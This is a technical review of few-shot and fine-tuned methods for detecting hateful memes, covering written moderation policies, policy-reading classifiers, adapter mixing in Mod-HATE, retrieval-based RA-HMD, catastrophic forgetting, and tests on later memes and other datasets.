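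The written policy helped mostly by specifying what the models should not flag. Given only the label names and definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding details about what each label covers, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. A rule for the snail memes should likewise allow jokes about parcels, because a model given only the information that snails can be hateful may flag too many of the memes.

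Majumdar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by closeness to the average post with each label, and by similarity to the post under review. Examples close to the average worked best for most models. Examples similar to the post under review worked badly because the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". This seems to contradict AHA-Memes, where similar examples helped.

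The difference probably lies in where the examples came from. Kmainasi and colleagues retrieved similar memes from a pool containing both hateful and harmless ones, so a harmless meme could be matched with other harmless ones. In the Bluesky test, the similar posts all came from those that moderators had labelled, while the safe examples came from a separate collection. The model was therefore given a harmless post with dozens of similar posts marked as violations and few, if any, similar posts marked as safe. A system that retrieves harmful examples should also retrieve harmless ones that resemble them.

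Past decisions also contain mistakes. The researchers reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged about 16% of them to be safe. A model given such decisions as examples may repeat the errors, whereas a moderator can correct a written policy directly. The examples also made each judgement several times slower, since the model had many more images to process.

The results apply only loosely to hateful memes. Six of Bluesky's nine labels concern sexual content, graphic images or self-harm. The prompt gave detailed rules for only these six, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for the other three, which are intolerance, threats and rudeness. The researchers also treated each post separately, so a reply that was insulting only in context could look harmless.

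Even a detailed policy leaves room for interpretation. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in each case, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.27). The models' citations can help a team find an ambiguous clause, though a model may cite a rule that played no part in its decision.

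### Classifiers that read a policy

Some companies have trained models to apply a policy that the user supplies. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) contrasts these models with older safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which come with fixed categories. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists nine categories for one version of Qwen3Guard, including violence, sexual content and copyright violation. None is named hate speech, and a team can't add a category for snail memes without more training.

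OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a written policy with each item and reasons about whether the item breaks it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used it to look for text meant to manipulate a language model, a task far from ordinary moderation. In principle, a platform could give it the snail rule on the day someone wrote it. Each judgement takes more compute, though, because the model has to read a long policy and write out its reasoning.

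*BELLS-O* (2026) tested the 20-billion-parameter version on text in eleven categories of harm, with 100 harmful items in each. The model caught 71% to 99% of them, depending on the category. This suggests that it can recognise most familiar kinds of harmful text, but these figures don't show how often it flags harmless items. The model reads only text, so another model would first have to describe a meme's image. If the description left out the snail emojis, the policy couldn't help the model detect the meme.

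Mistral's Shieldstral reads both images and a supplied policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared it with the general-purpose Mistral model on which it is based, giving both the full Bluesky policy. They made the same comparison between Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4. These are the results on the random posts:

| Model | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, general-purpose | 9.7% | 22% | 88% |
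| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 7% | 96% |
| Llama 4, general-purpose | 6.7% | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 16% | 50% |

Shieldstral caught slightly more of the harmful posts than Mistral but flagged a third of all posts. Both models had an F1 score of 91% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were harmful. A test set made up mostly of harmful posts would therefore not have shown that Shieldstral flagged too many posts.

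Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's policy than with its own categories, which gave 9% precision and 42% recall. So it responded to the new policy to some extent, but its safety training seems to have made it worse at this job than the model it came from. Both specialist models are designed mainly to check conversations with AI systems, which may explain why they struggled with social media posts. The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, so it doesn't show that every policy-reading classifier has this weakness. But its results are a good reason for a platform to try a general-purpose model first.

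### Learning from demonstrations or copying them

Examples may improve a model's performance without teaching it what makes a meme harmful. They could show it the answer format, or suggest how often to answer "harmful". The model could also copy the label of whichever example looks most like the new post.

Several of these results suggest that models use such shortcuts. Five random memes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 by only half a point, though they should have helped more if the model had learned a general idea of hate from its examples. Similar memes helped much more, but they may have either shown the model a relevant distinction or only given it a label to copy. In the Bluesky test, surrounding a post with similar violations led models to flag too much, as would happen if they were copying labels.

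Flamingo's design made it hard to compare pictures in detail. When processing a piece of text, the model had direct access only to the image immediately before it, and information about earlier images came only through the language part of the model. It might therefore have detected that two captions were similar but missed a small difference between the pictures. Newer models have different designs, so this limit doesn't necessarily apply to them.

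Models use the labels, at least in text. In the experiments described earlier, flipping the labels made a language model much less accurate, which couldn't have happened if it had taken only the format from the examples. But a model can follow labels without understanding the reason for them. If a simple vote among the same five retrieved labels did just as well as the model, the model would be adding little to the retrieval. Kmainasi and colleagues don't report this comparison.

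A team can test for copying with posts whose appearance and meaning point in opposite directions. For the sample prompt above, it could use these two:

- A snail on the same doorstep, with the caption "Forty minutes to cross the mat". It looks like the harmful first example, but it is harmless.
- A parcel on a doormat, with the caption "Veldian delivery. Salt before opening". It resembles the harmless joke about a late parcel, but it is harmful.

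A model that copies labels from similar examples will tend to get both posts wrong. If a model gets both right, the team should run them again with the rule but without the examples, and then with neither. A model that still answers correctly with neither could already judge these posts without help. If it needs the rule but not the examples, the team can leave the examples out and process less text. Two posts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a team can write twenty such pairs in an afternoon and will learn more about copying from them than from a larger set of ordinary memes.

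## Tuning part of a model on a few examples

A fine-tuned model doesn't have to process the same examples with every post, and with plenty of labels it also works better than a prompted one. On Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic memes, fine-tuning on 3,500 labels beat the best prompt for the same model by six points of macro-F1. But a model fine-tuned on only eight labels can easily learn the wrong thing.

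### Why eight memes are too few for a whole model

Training favours any change that brings the model's answers closer to the labels, even if the change has nothing to do with hate. If the four harmful snail posts all happened to be phone screenshots and the harmless ones weren't, a model that flagged every phone screenshot would match all the labels.

Coincidences like this are common in small sets. Suppose a model can detect 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in half of all posts. The chance that a given feature matches all eight labels is 1 in 256, so about four of the 1,000 will match by luck. With 20 labels, the chance for each feature falls to about one in a million. A model with seven billion weights can represent far more than 1,000 features, and it can also memorise the eight posts. A model that relies on chance matches or memorised posts is overfitting, which means it gets its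 training examples right and new posts wrong.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A large model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a grid. A low-rank adapter leaves the original grid W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

new W = W + A × B.

If W has *p* rows and *q* columns, then A has *p* rows and *r* columns, and B has *r* rows and *q* columns, where *r* is the rank. For example, when W is a 3 × 3 grid and the rank is 1, A could be the column (1, 2, 0) and B the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Their product has the rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). The six trained numbers in A and B set all nine changes to W, but they can only produce changes in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

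The reduction is much larger for real models. A grid of 4,096 × 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that grid has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. If a model has 32 layers and engineers adapt two such grids in each, they train about 8.4 million weights.

Training then takes much less computation, but with only eight memes to train on, there are still about a million weights to train per meme. An adapter trained from scratch on so few examples can overfit too.

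### Mod-HATE: three adapters and three numbers

Cao and colleagues got around this by training their adapters on other tasks first. Their system, Mod-HATE, uses LLaMA-7B, a language model that can't see images. One program reads the text on the meme, and a second writes a short caption for the picture. The researchers then trained three adapters of rank 16:

- The hate-speech adapter learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a written post was hate speech.
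- The comprehension adapter learned to explain what a meme means, from a general collection of memes with written meanings.
- The interpretation adapter learned to explain why a hateful meme is hateful. All of its training memes were hateful.

To adapt the system to a new kind of meme, they learned only three numbers, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, which set the strength of each adapter in a mixture:

mixed A = *s*₁A₁ + *s*₂A₂ + *s*₃A₃,

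and the same for B. A search program tries different values for the three numbers, checks how well the model then answers "yes" or "no" on the few labelled memes, and continues the search near the better values. A penalty on large numbers discourages extreme mixtures. With only three numbers to set, the system has little room to memorise anything.

The software mixes the A grids and the B grids separately, then multiplies the two results. A strength of 0.46 therefore reduces an adapter's own change to 0.46², or about 21%, of its full size. The product also contains terms that combine one adapter's A with another's B, and no earlier training shaped those combinations.

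Mod-HATE also depends on much more labelled data than the few example memes. Each adapter needed its own training set, and the explanations for the interpretation adapter came from a dataset built on Hateful Memes, which is also one of the three test datasets. The results on MAMI and HarM are therefore a better test of how well the method adapts to new memes.

### What the few memes added

A 4-shot test again uses eight memes in total, and an 8-shot test uses 16. Cao and colleagues repeated each test with five random sets of examples and averaged the results.

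| Test set | Accuracy of always answering "harmless" | 4-shot AUROC | 4-shot accuracy | 8-shot AUROC | 8-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 50.6% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 57.4% |
| MAMI | 49.7% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 67.2% | 61.1% |
| HarM | 65.0% | 73.4% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 69.5% |

These scores beat every prompt-based method in the comparison. The best of these methods on MAMI and HarM, a nine-billion-weight version of OpenFlamingo, had 4-shot AUROCs of 59.8% and 63.6% respectively. Mod-HATE's AUROC also varied little between sets of examples, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, compared with 9.2 points for OPT-30B on HarM.

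Stability is useful to a team that has only one set of examples. But if the results barely depend on which eight memes the system learns from, it may not be learning much from any of them. The AUROC even fell slightly on all three datasets when the number of memes doubled.

The learned strengths support the same conclusion. In the 4-shot tests, the hate-speech adapter's average strength was between 0.42 and 0.49 on every dataset, the interpretation adapter's was between 0.45 and 0.48, and the comprehension adapter's was almost zero. The differences between datasets were not much larger than the differences between random sets of examples from the same dataset. Mod-HATE therefore learned nearly the same mixture for racist, misogynous and Covid-19 memes. An obvious check would be to fix the hate-speech and interpretation strengths at 0.45 and use no labelled memes, but Cao and colleagues don't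 report doing this.

### Better ranking or a better threshold?

They did test each adapter alone, without any labelled memes from the test datasets. The table compares the two stronger adapters with the full 4-shot system. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the accuracy.

| Test set | Hate-speech adapter alone | Interpretation adapter alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 64.3%, 56.0% | 56.8%, 49.4% | 64.5%, 58.0% |
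| MAMI | 72.7%, 53.6% | 56.9%, 50.5% | 67.4%, 61.0% |
| HarM | 74.3%, 65.5% | 60.9%, 35.0% | 73.4%, 69.4% |

The full system ranked the memes no better than the hate-speech adapter did. It was 0.2 points ahead on Hateful Memes, 0.9 behind on HarM and 5.3 behind on MAMI. Yet its accuracy was higher on all three, most of all on MAMI, where its ranking was furthest behind. Accuracy can rise while ranking gets worse only if the threshold is better placed.

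This may have happened because the two adapters leaned in opposite directions. The hate-speech adapter alone leaned towards "no", as its HarM result showed earlier. The interpretation adapter leaned towards "yes". Its accuracy on Hateful Memes and HarM is exactly what it would get by flagging every meme, as one might expect after training only on hateful ones. Mixing the two in roughly equal parts produces a detector that leans less strongly either way.

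So the labelled memes, together with the second adapter, seem mainly to have corrected the threshold. A team could try to do that more directly by keeping the hate-speech adapter and using the eight memes to choose a threshold for its score. If the scores for hateful and harmless memes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 72.7% would allow an accuracy of about 66% on MAMI with the ideal threshold, compared with Mod-HATE's 61.0%. Eight memes are too few to locate the ideal threshold reliably, so the real accuracy would probably be lower. Even so, any few-shot tuning method ought to beat this baseline.

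The HarM accuracy of 69.4% also looks less impressive as a count. It is about 16 more correct answers out of 354 than a detector would get by calling every meme harmless. Two detectors that a moderator would regard as very different could both score about that. One might catch 38 of the 124 harmful memes with 22 false alarms, and the other 78 with 62 false alarms.

Some of Mod-HATE's mistakes come from its design. It uses the same mixture of adapters for every meme, and in one example the hate-speech adapter alone caught a sexist caption that the full system missed. Mod-HATE also relies on image captions, which can leave out details such as the snail emojis over a family's faces in one meme.

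### RA-HMD: tuning once, then updating the examples

Another option is to tune the model beforehand on plenty of older memes and use retrieval to handle the new ones. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*. They train RA-HMD, the vision-language detector described under stored examples, in two stages.

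The first stage trains a low-rank adapter for the vision-language model and two small additions: a network that turns the model's internal representation of a meme into an embedding, and a classifier that uses this embedding. The model must also still produce the word "hateful" or "benign" itself. An earlier attempt used the model's representation directly as the embedding and reached about 77% accuracy on Hateful Memes, but the model could no longer write coherent text.

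In the second stage, they freeze the large model and its adapter and train only the two additions, using contrastive learning much as in their 2023 system. The system again classifies an unfamiliar kind of meme by a vote among the nearest stored examples.

The order of training matters. The researchers trained on HarM and used Hateful Memes for both the stored examples and the test. Training in two stages gave an AUROC of 77.1%, compared with 74.4% for the first stage alone and 72.2% for doing everything at once.

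They tested RA-HMD on six datasets, after tuning the model both on the same dataset and on a different one. Two of the datasets have not come up before: MultiOFF, a small set of memes about the 2016 American election, and PrideMM, which covers attitudes to LGBTQ+ people. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Test set | Ordinary tuning on another dataset, 4-shot prompt | RA-HMD tuned on another dataset, with a vote | RA-HMD tuned on this dataset |
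|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 60.6% | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| HarM | 62.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| MAMI | 66.0% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
| Harm-P | 56.4% | 64.5% | 91.6% |
| MultiOFF | 62.0% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| PrideMM | 55.4% | 69.3% | 78.1% |

The vote also scored between 2.7 and 13.3 points higher than GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was given only a general question about hate or abuse. On Harm-P, though, voting achieved little of the gain that tuning on the right dataset would have brought, so storing new examples does not reliably replace retraining.

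Mei and colleagues list these results beside Mod-HATE's under low-resource methods, but RA-HMD used far more labelled examples. Mod-HATE learned from eight or 16 memes of the new kind, while RA-HMD's votes drew on the whole training set of each new dataset. The smallest training set, MultiOFF's, had 445 memes, and on that dataset the vote got only about four more memes right than giving every meme the same label would have.

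RA-HMD's results with 4-shot prompts in place of the vote are closer to the few-shot case. Its accuracy was 63.5% on Hateful Memes and 68.1% on HarM, compared with 63.8% and 67.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B without any tuning. Without a large store of relevant labels, the special training made almost no difference to accuracy.

### What thousands of labels add

Two newer systems show how much a detector can learn from a full training set. Both are based on how human moderators are trained.

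Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, first train a model to apply a policy manual and name the type of attack or the group attacked. They then train it to write an explanation before each decision, using rewards for correct answers, a bonus when the explanation leads to a confident correct answer, and a penalty for a confident mistake. The model's macro-F1 was 81.1% on Hateful Memes and 82.3% on MAMI.

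Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, went slightly further with ProKDA. Software looks up the people, events and symbols in each training meme on Wikipedia and writes an account of what the meme means. The model learns from these accounts first, then from the yes-or-no labels, and finally gets extra training on the memes it is least sure about. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

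| Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Yes-or-no labels only | 75.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| ProKDA | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

Mod-HATE scores 58.0% on Hateful Memes, far below ProKDA's 83.5%, but part of that gap comes from Mod-HATE's older, text-only model. The 20-point gain within the same model is a fairer measure of how much performance a team loses when it has almost no labels.

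ProKDA's training steps may still be useful to such a team. On Hateful Memes, teaching the background before the labels raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.9%, while the extra training on uncertain memes added only 1.6 points. Part of the larger gain may come from the accounts' use of additional labels that name the group under attack. Even so, the result suggests that explaining why a meme is hateful can teach a model more than the label alone. A person could write explanations for eight memes in perhaps an hour, but Xu and colleagues trained on full datasets, so whether eight would be enough is unknown.

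### Retraining time and forgetting

Computing time is a small part of the cost of tuning. Mei and colleagues trained RA-HMD in under four hours on one consumer graphics card, for less than a dollar. Choosing Mod-HATE's three numbers takes about 21 gigabytes of graphics memory, which one such card can provide. A team could therefore retrain every night, but it would have to check each time that the new version still catches what the old one caught.

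Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills quickly when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that training on the new task moves the weights away from the values that suited the old one. For example, a model might have a single weight *w*, with an error of (*w* − 2)² on old memes and (*w* − 6)² on new ones. Training on old memes sets *w* to 2. Training only on new memes then moves it to 6, which raises the error on old memes from 0 to 16. Training on both equally would bring *w* to 4, with an error of 4 on each.

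*Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025) observed this in detectors trained on one news event after another to spot misinformation from images and text. A detector usually did best on an event immediately after training on it, and its accuracy on that event then gradually declined. The paper's method reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

There are signs of a similar problem with memes. Without tuning or examples, Qwen2-VL-7B classified 64.1% of HarM's memes correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, it classified 55.2% correctly. Its AUROC fell only from 64.8% to 63.0%, so most of the lost accuracy was probably due to a poorly placed threshold, which a team can fix with far fewer labels than it would need to restore a lost skill. On MAMI, the same tuning raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered AUROC by 5.1 points. The model had never trained on HarM or MAMI, so these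 changes show damage to its general ability rather than forgetting of what it had learned from either dataset.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of older harms into the new training data. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) describes a version for harmful online behaviour that uses outside knowledge to create altered copies of the stored examples. Replay is harder to use with very few new labels. Eight new memes among 3,000 old ones are 0.27% of the data, so they may have little effect on the model. If engineers repeat each one 100 times to compensate, the model is more likely to memorise them.

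Adapters offer a simpler safeguard because they leave the original weights intact, so removing a new adapter restores the old detector exactly. A team can also run both versions and flag a post if either one does, which keeps everything the old detector caught. This doubles the computation and can increase false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%. A dozen adapters, one for each new variant, could wrongly flag up to 12%, so the team would eventually have to merge them and test again for forgetting.

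## Testing on later memes and other kinds of harm

A detector that works on current memes may miss later ones. Most published scores don't measure this, because researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets. Memes in both sets then come from the same months and sources, and often use the same templates.

### What a random split hides

Suppose a dataset contains five memes on each template, and a random 80% of the memes go into the training set. A test meme's template is new to the detector only if the other four memes on it are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A detector could therefore do well by memorising which templates are usually hateful, but fail on new templates. A random split also lets the detector train on memes posted after those in the test set, which is impossible in real use.

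Some datasets even have the same meme in both the training and test sets. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found many duplicates across the training, validation and test sets of Harm-P, the political memes that Pramanick and colleagues released. After the duplicates were removed, the best of nine systems correctly classified 67.6% of the remaining 319 test memes. Mei and colleagues' RA-HMD had scored 91.6% on Harm-P. The gap isn't an exact measure of the duplicates' effect, because the systems differ and the cleaning also shrank the training set. Still, a score above 90% on Harm-P is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the dataset produced it.

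### Four harder tests

Each of these tests keeps a different kind of meme out of the training data.

| Test | What the detector doesn't see in training | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates | Anything posted after a chosen day | It can cope with the next few weeks or months |
| Unseen templates | Any meme on certain templates | It can recognise a message on a new picture |
| Unseen targets | Any meme about certain groups | It can recognise a familiar attack on a new group |
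| Other datasets | Any meme from another collection | It doesn't depend on one team's sources and labelling habits |

A date split is the closest to real use, but other things often change along with the date. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) dealt with this by keeping everything except time fixed in its experiments on text classifiers. For memes, that would mean using the same sources, labelling rule and number of training examples for every period.

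To split memes by template, a team first has to work out which ones share a template. Bates and colleagues built a tool for this, TSplit, from 5,220 templates and about 49,500 examples on Know Your Meme. It measures how far each template's known examples lie from the template in CLIP's embedding space, and uses a typical distance, such as the median, as the cut-off. If three examples lie at distances of 4, 5 and 9, the median is 5, so a new meme at a distance of 6 doesn't count as using the template, though it would if the cut-off were the maximum. TSplit then puts all memes that use the same template on the same side of the split.

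A meme that matches no known template gets its own identifier. Ten memes on a new template would therefore get ten identifiers and could end up on both sides of the split, so a team should also group near-identical images before splitting. Hazman and colleagues did something similar when they cleaned a list of templates, treating two as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.85 or if one was a cropped version of the other.

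In one set of experiments, Bates and colleagues used TSplit to choose training memes but kept each dataset's original test set. Those results show that the choice of training memes matters, but not how much accuracy a detector loses on unseen templates.

A proper test on unseen targets would train a detector on a dataset with every meme about one group left out, then test it on those memes. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* describes a test of generalisation across targets, but its experiment trained detectors on Covid-19 and political memes together and then tested them on both, so neither topic was new. The experiment does show that a wider range of training memes doesn't automatically make a detector better at each kind. Adding the Covid-19 memes lowered the AUROC of SHIELD, the paper's own system, from 72.6% to 67.6% on political memes.

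Testing on another dataset usually changes the target, the templates, the dates and the labelling rule all at once. This makes the test demanding, but a low score doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

### Test memes that a model has already seen

Facebook released Hateful Memes in 2020, and many models have since trained on huge collections of web pages. Some of those pages may have included the test memes, their labels or papers that discuss them. If so, a model's score partly measures what it memorized in training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdamMeme*, call such leakage inevitable for fixed test sets.

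New memes avoid the problem. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built MuPHI, a dataset of 1,630 memes, by generating images and overlaying captions. Many of the memes come in pairs that share an image but have different captions, one harmful and one harmless. One harmful meme shows banknotes coming out of a small machine with the caption "look like a million bucks", which hints at counterfeiting. Given no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 81.1% on MuPHI and 71.7% on Hateful Memes.

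If GPT-5.5 had simply memorised Hateful Memes, it should have scored higher on that dataset than on the new memes, but it scored lower. Some leakage is still possible, because the new memes need no knowledge of politics or popular culture and may just be easier. A cleaner check would compare old and new memes from the same source, labelled under the same rule. For a new variant, the simplest protection is to test only on memes posted after the model's training data ends.

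### What happens to text detectors over time

Researchers have studied how classifiers age much more thoroughly for text than for memes. *HALTT* (2026) reviews this work and reports that hate-speech classifiers consistently perform much worse on text from long before or after their training period. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) trained comment-moderation classifiers on one four-month period and tested them on others. Performance generally fell as the gap grew, but mainly on later comments, with little or no loss on earlier ones. The paper suggests that this is because news vocabulary accumulates, so later comments still contain many of the older words. Covid-19 especially hurt classifiers trained before the pandemic because it introduced so many new words at once.

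*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, without giving them examples. Most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. For GPT-4o, the best model, the F1 score on the hateful class fell from 76% to 60%.

Most of this fall in F1 seems to be due to hateful posts becoming rarer, which lowers F1 even if a model detects them equally well. One small model in the test caught no hateful posts in either year. If it called every post non-hateful, its F1 on the non-hateful class would be 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of non-hateful posts. Its scores of 67.1% and 82.8% therefore imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and only 29% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores correspond to catching about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagging about 31% of non-hateful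 posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. By this calculation, the change in the mix of posts caused roughly four-fifths of the fall.

All of the posts also date from before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The test therefore shows how the model handles posts from different years, but not how it would handle posts written after its training data ended.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues have better evidence that models struggle with new words. They used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence has an ordinary word and the other has a recently coined word with the same meaning, so both should get the same label. GPT-4o changed its answer for 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Google's Perspective API, a specialised toxicity detector, changed its answer for only 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1. The rate of changed answers means little without a second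 measure such as macro-F1, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never changes its answer.

They also checked whether the models that did best on standard benchmarks did best on the dated posts. The correlations between the two rankings were between −0.15 and −0.28, but with so few models, every 90% interval included zero. The results don't show that benchmark rankings predict performance over time, or that models with higher benchmark rankings do worse.

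### Moving from one meme dataset to another

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) trained three older models on each of three meme datasets and tested them on all three. The table gives macro-F1 for one model, VisualBERT.

| Trained on | Tested on HarM | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarM | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| MAMI | 39% | 85% | 51% |
| Hateful Memes | 44% | 60% | 66% |

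Across the three models, average macro-F1 fell from about 76% on the dataset used for training to 47% on the others. A model trained on misogynous memes scored 39% on Covid-19 memes, about what it would get on HarM's usual test set by calling every meme harmless. Some of the loss may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, as with Mod-HATE's adapters, but macro-F1 alone can't show how much.

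What the models learned from the words carried over better than what they learned from the pictures. A text-only classifier trained on about 107,000 written posts did almost as well on the memes as the models trained on a different meme dataset. Aggarwal and colleagues also hid pieces of each meme's text and image to see how one model's output changed, and estimated that the text accounted for 83% of the influence on that output on average.

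Another test used hateful memes of well-known figures and harmless versions of them, made by changing either the words or the person shown. The model trained on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 75% on the memes with changed words and 43% on those with changed pictures. A detector with this weakness would be least reliable when posters move the same caption to a new image. All three models predate the current generation of vision-language models, so the exact figures are out of date.

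Saha and colleagues found that newer models still lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on, though often less than older models do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each of four datasets. Its macro-F1 on HarM was 76.9% after training on HarM, and between 55.6% and 66.0% after training on one of the others. Comparing scores on the same test set is fairer than comparing a model's score on its own dataset with its average elsewhere, because the datasets differ in difficulty. For instance, the version trained on Hateful Memes scored 62.1% on that dataset and 74.8% on MuPHI, which it wasn't trained on.

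They report much larger losses for retrieval-guided contrastive learning, which Mei and colleagues introduced in 2023. After training on Harm-P, its macro-F1 was 89.5% on Harm-P and averaged 39.4% on the other datasets. Two versions' scores on HarM, 18.5% and 20.1%, look suspicious. Calling every meme harmful would score about 26%, and calling every meme harmless about 39%. A detector that had learned nothing relevant should score near one of those figures. Scoring below both means getting most memes wrong, which suggests that the answers were reversed or that something else went wrong in the set-up.

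Saha and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by rewarding the model's reasoning as well as its answer. They first trained the model on labels, then trained it to write explanations, using a second model to check whether each explanation combined evidence from the picture and the words. In tests starting from three of the datasets, this raised macro-F1 on unseen datasets in all 27 cases, by an average of 2.5 points.

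It worsened results on seven of the nine such tests that started from Hateful Memes. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-VL, whose score on Hateful Memes rose from 60.4% to 78.5% while its average on the other three datasets fell by 9.7 points. A team that tested only on Hateful Memes would have counted this as a large improvement. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels in the dataset may be the cause, which is plausible but untested.

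### RepMD: a graph of how harmful memes are designed

Jiang and colleagues designed RepMD specifically for memes that change. It is based on their argument that the idea behind an attack often stays the same when the picture and target change. RepMD uses old memes that models misjudged to build a guide to how people design such memes. When a new meme arrives, RepMD gives the relevant parts of the guide to a vision-language model, without changing the model's weights.

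The first half of the process builds the guide:

1. *Find the failures.* Five vision-language models judge a collection of older, labelled memes. RepMD keeps the ones that at least three of the five get wrong.
2. *Explain them.* A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the failed answers and writes a reason for each failure. It also files the meme under one of seven broad types, such as gender, religion or politics, and then under narrower ones. RepMD adds a summary of the reasons to the detection prompt and repeats the process, so the failures that remain are the ones a better prompt can't fix.
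3. *Reconstruct the design.* For each part of a failed meme, the larger model asks what could replace it, why the poster might have chosen it, and whether the replacement would be harmful too. The answers become a series of steps leading to a goal, joined by "and", "or" and "not".
4. *Join and prune.* RepMD links the steps from all the memes into one graph and removes those that largely repeat others.

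One meme directs a complaint about parenting at "crazy" women. The first step in making it is to write a general statement that parenting is hard, and the second is to look for pictures that suit it. Both steps are harmless. The harm comes from the third step, which is to pick a picture that blames the problem on women. Comparing each element with a harmless alternative shows which choice makes the meme an attack. This layout comes from attack trees, diagrams that security engineers use to list the ways someone could break into a system.

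For the pruning, RepMD compares the wording of the steps and gives each pair a score:

score = similarity of a step to its goal − similarity of that step to another step,

with any negative result set to zero. A step with a similarity of 0.7 to its goal and 0.6 to another step scores only 0.1, because it adds little that the other step doesn't already cover. If the second similarity were 0.2, the score would be 0.5. RepMD puts the scores in a grid and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a grid of numbers, to decide which parts to drop. It aims to keep at least 75% of the graph. This takes about five seconds per old meme, compared with more than 50 when GPT-4o does the pruning.

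When a new meme arrives, the system analyses it with the same prompts, finds related points in the graph and collects the steps connected to them. It writes these steps out as plain text. The vision-language model turns them into guidance for this meme, then uses the guidance to decide whether the meme is harmful.

### RepMD on other kinds of harm

Jiang and colleagues tested RepMD on GOAT-Bench's 6,626 memes, which they sorted into racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity. In one version of the test, the graph came from older memes of the same kind as the test memes. In the other, it came only from the other four kinds. These are the average accuracies:

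| System | No graph | Graph from the same kind | Graph from other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro | 69.9% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.4% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

The paper's main figures are accuracies of 81.1% and 78.7% for Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, although GPT-4o did slightly better on both. With this many test memes, chance would move an accuracy of 80% by only about one point either way, so the gains over the plain models are real on this data. GPT-4o gained 12.9 points from a graph covering the same kind of harm and 10.6 points from a graph covering other kinds, so about four-fifths of the benefit carried over.

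The graph contributed much of this gain. When GPT-4o had to invent the design steps without looking any up, its accuracy on other kinds of harm was only 70.9%. Choosing old memes by image similarity gave 77.1%, so this simpler search of the same material would have brought most of the gain.

The test is easier than detecting a new variant because the system had tens of thousands of older memes to draw on and the five kinds overlap. Jiang and colleagues had to move 110 misogynous memes that were filed under hatefulness in GOAT-Bench. Sarcasm also isn't a kind of harm, so good results on it are little evidence of how well the system would work for moderation.

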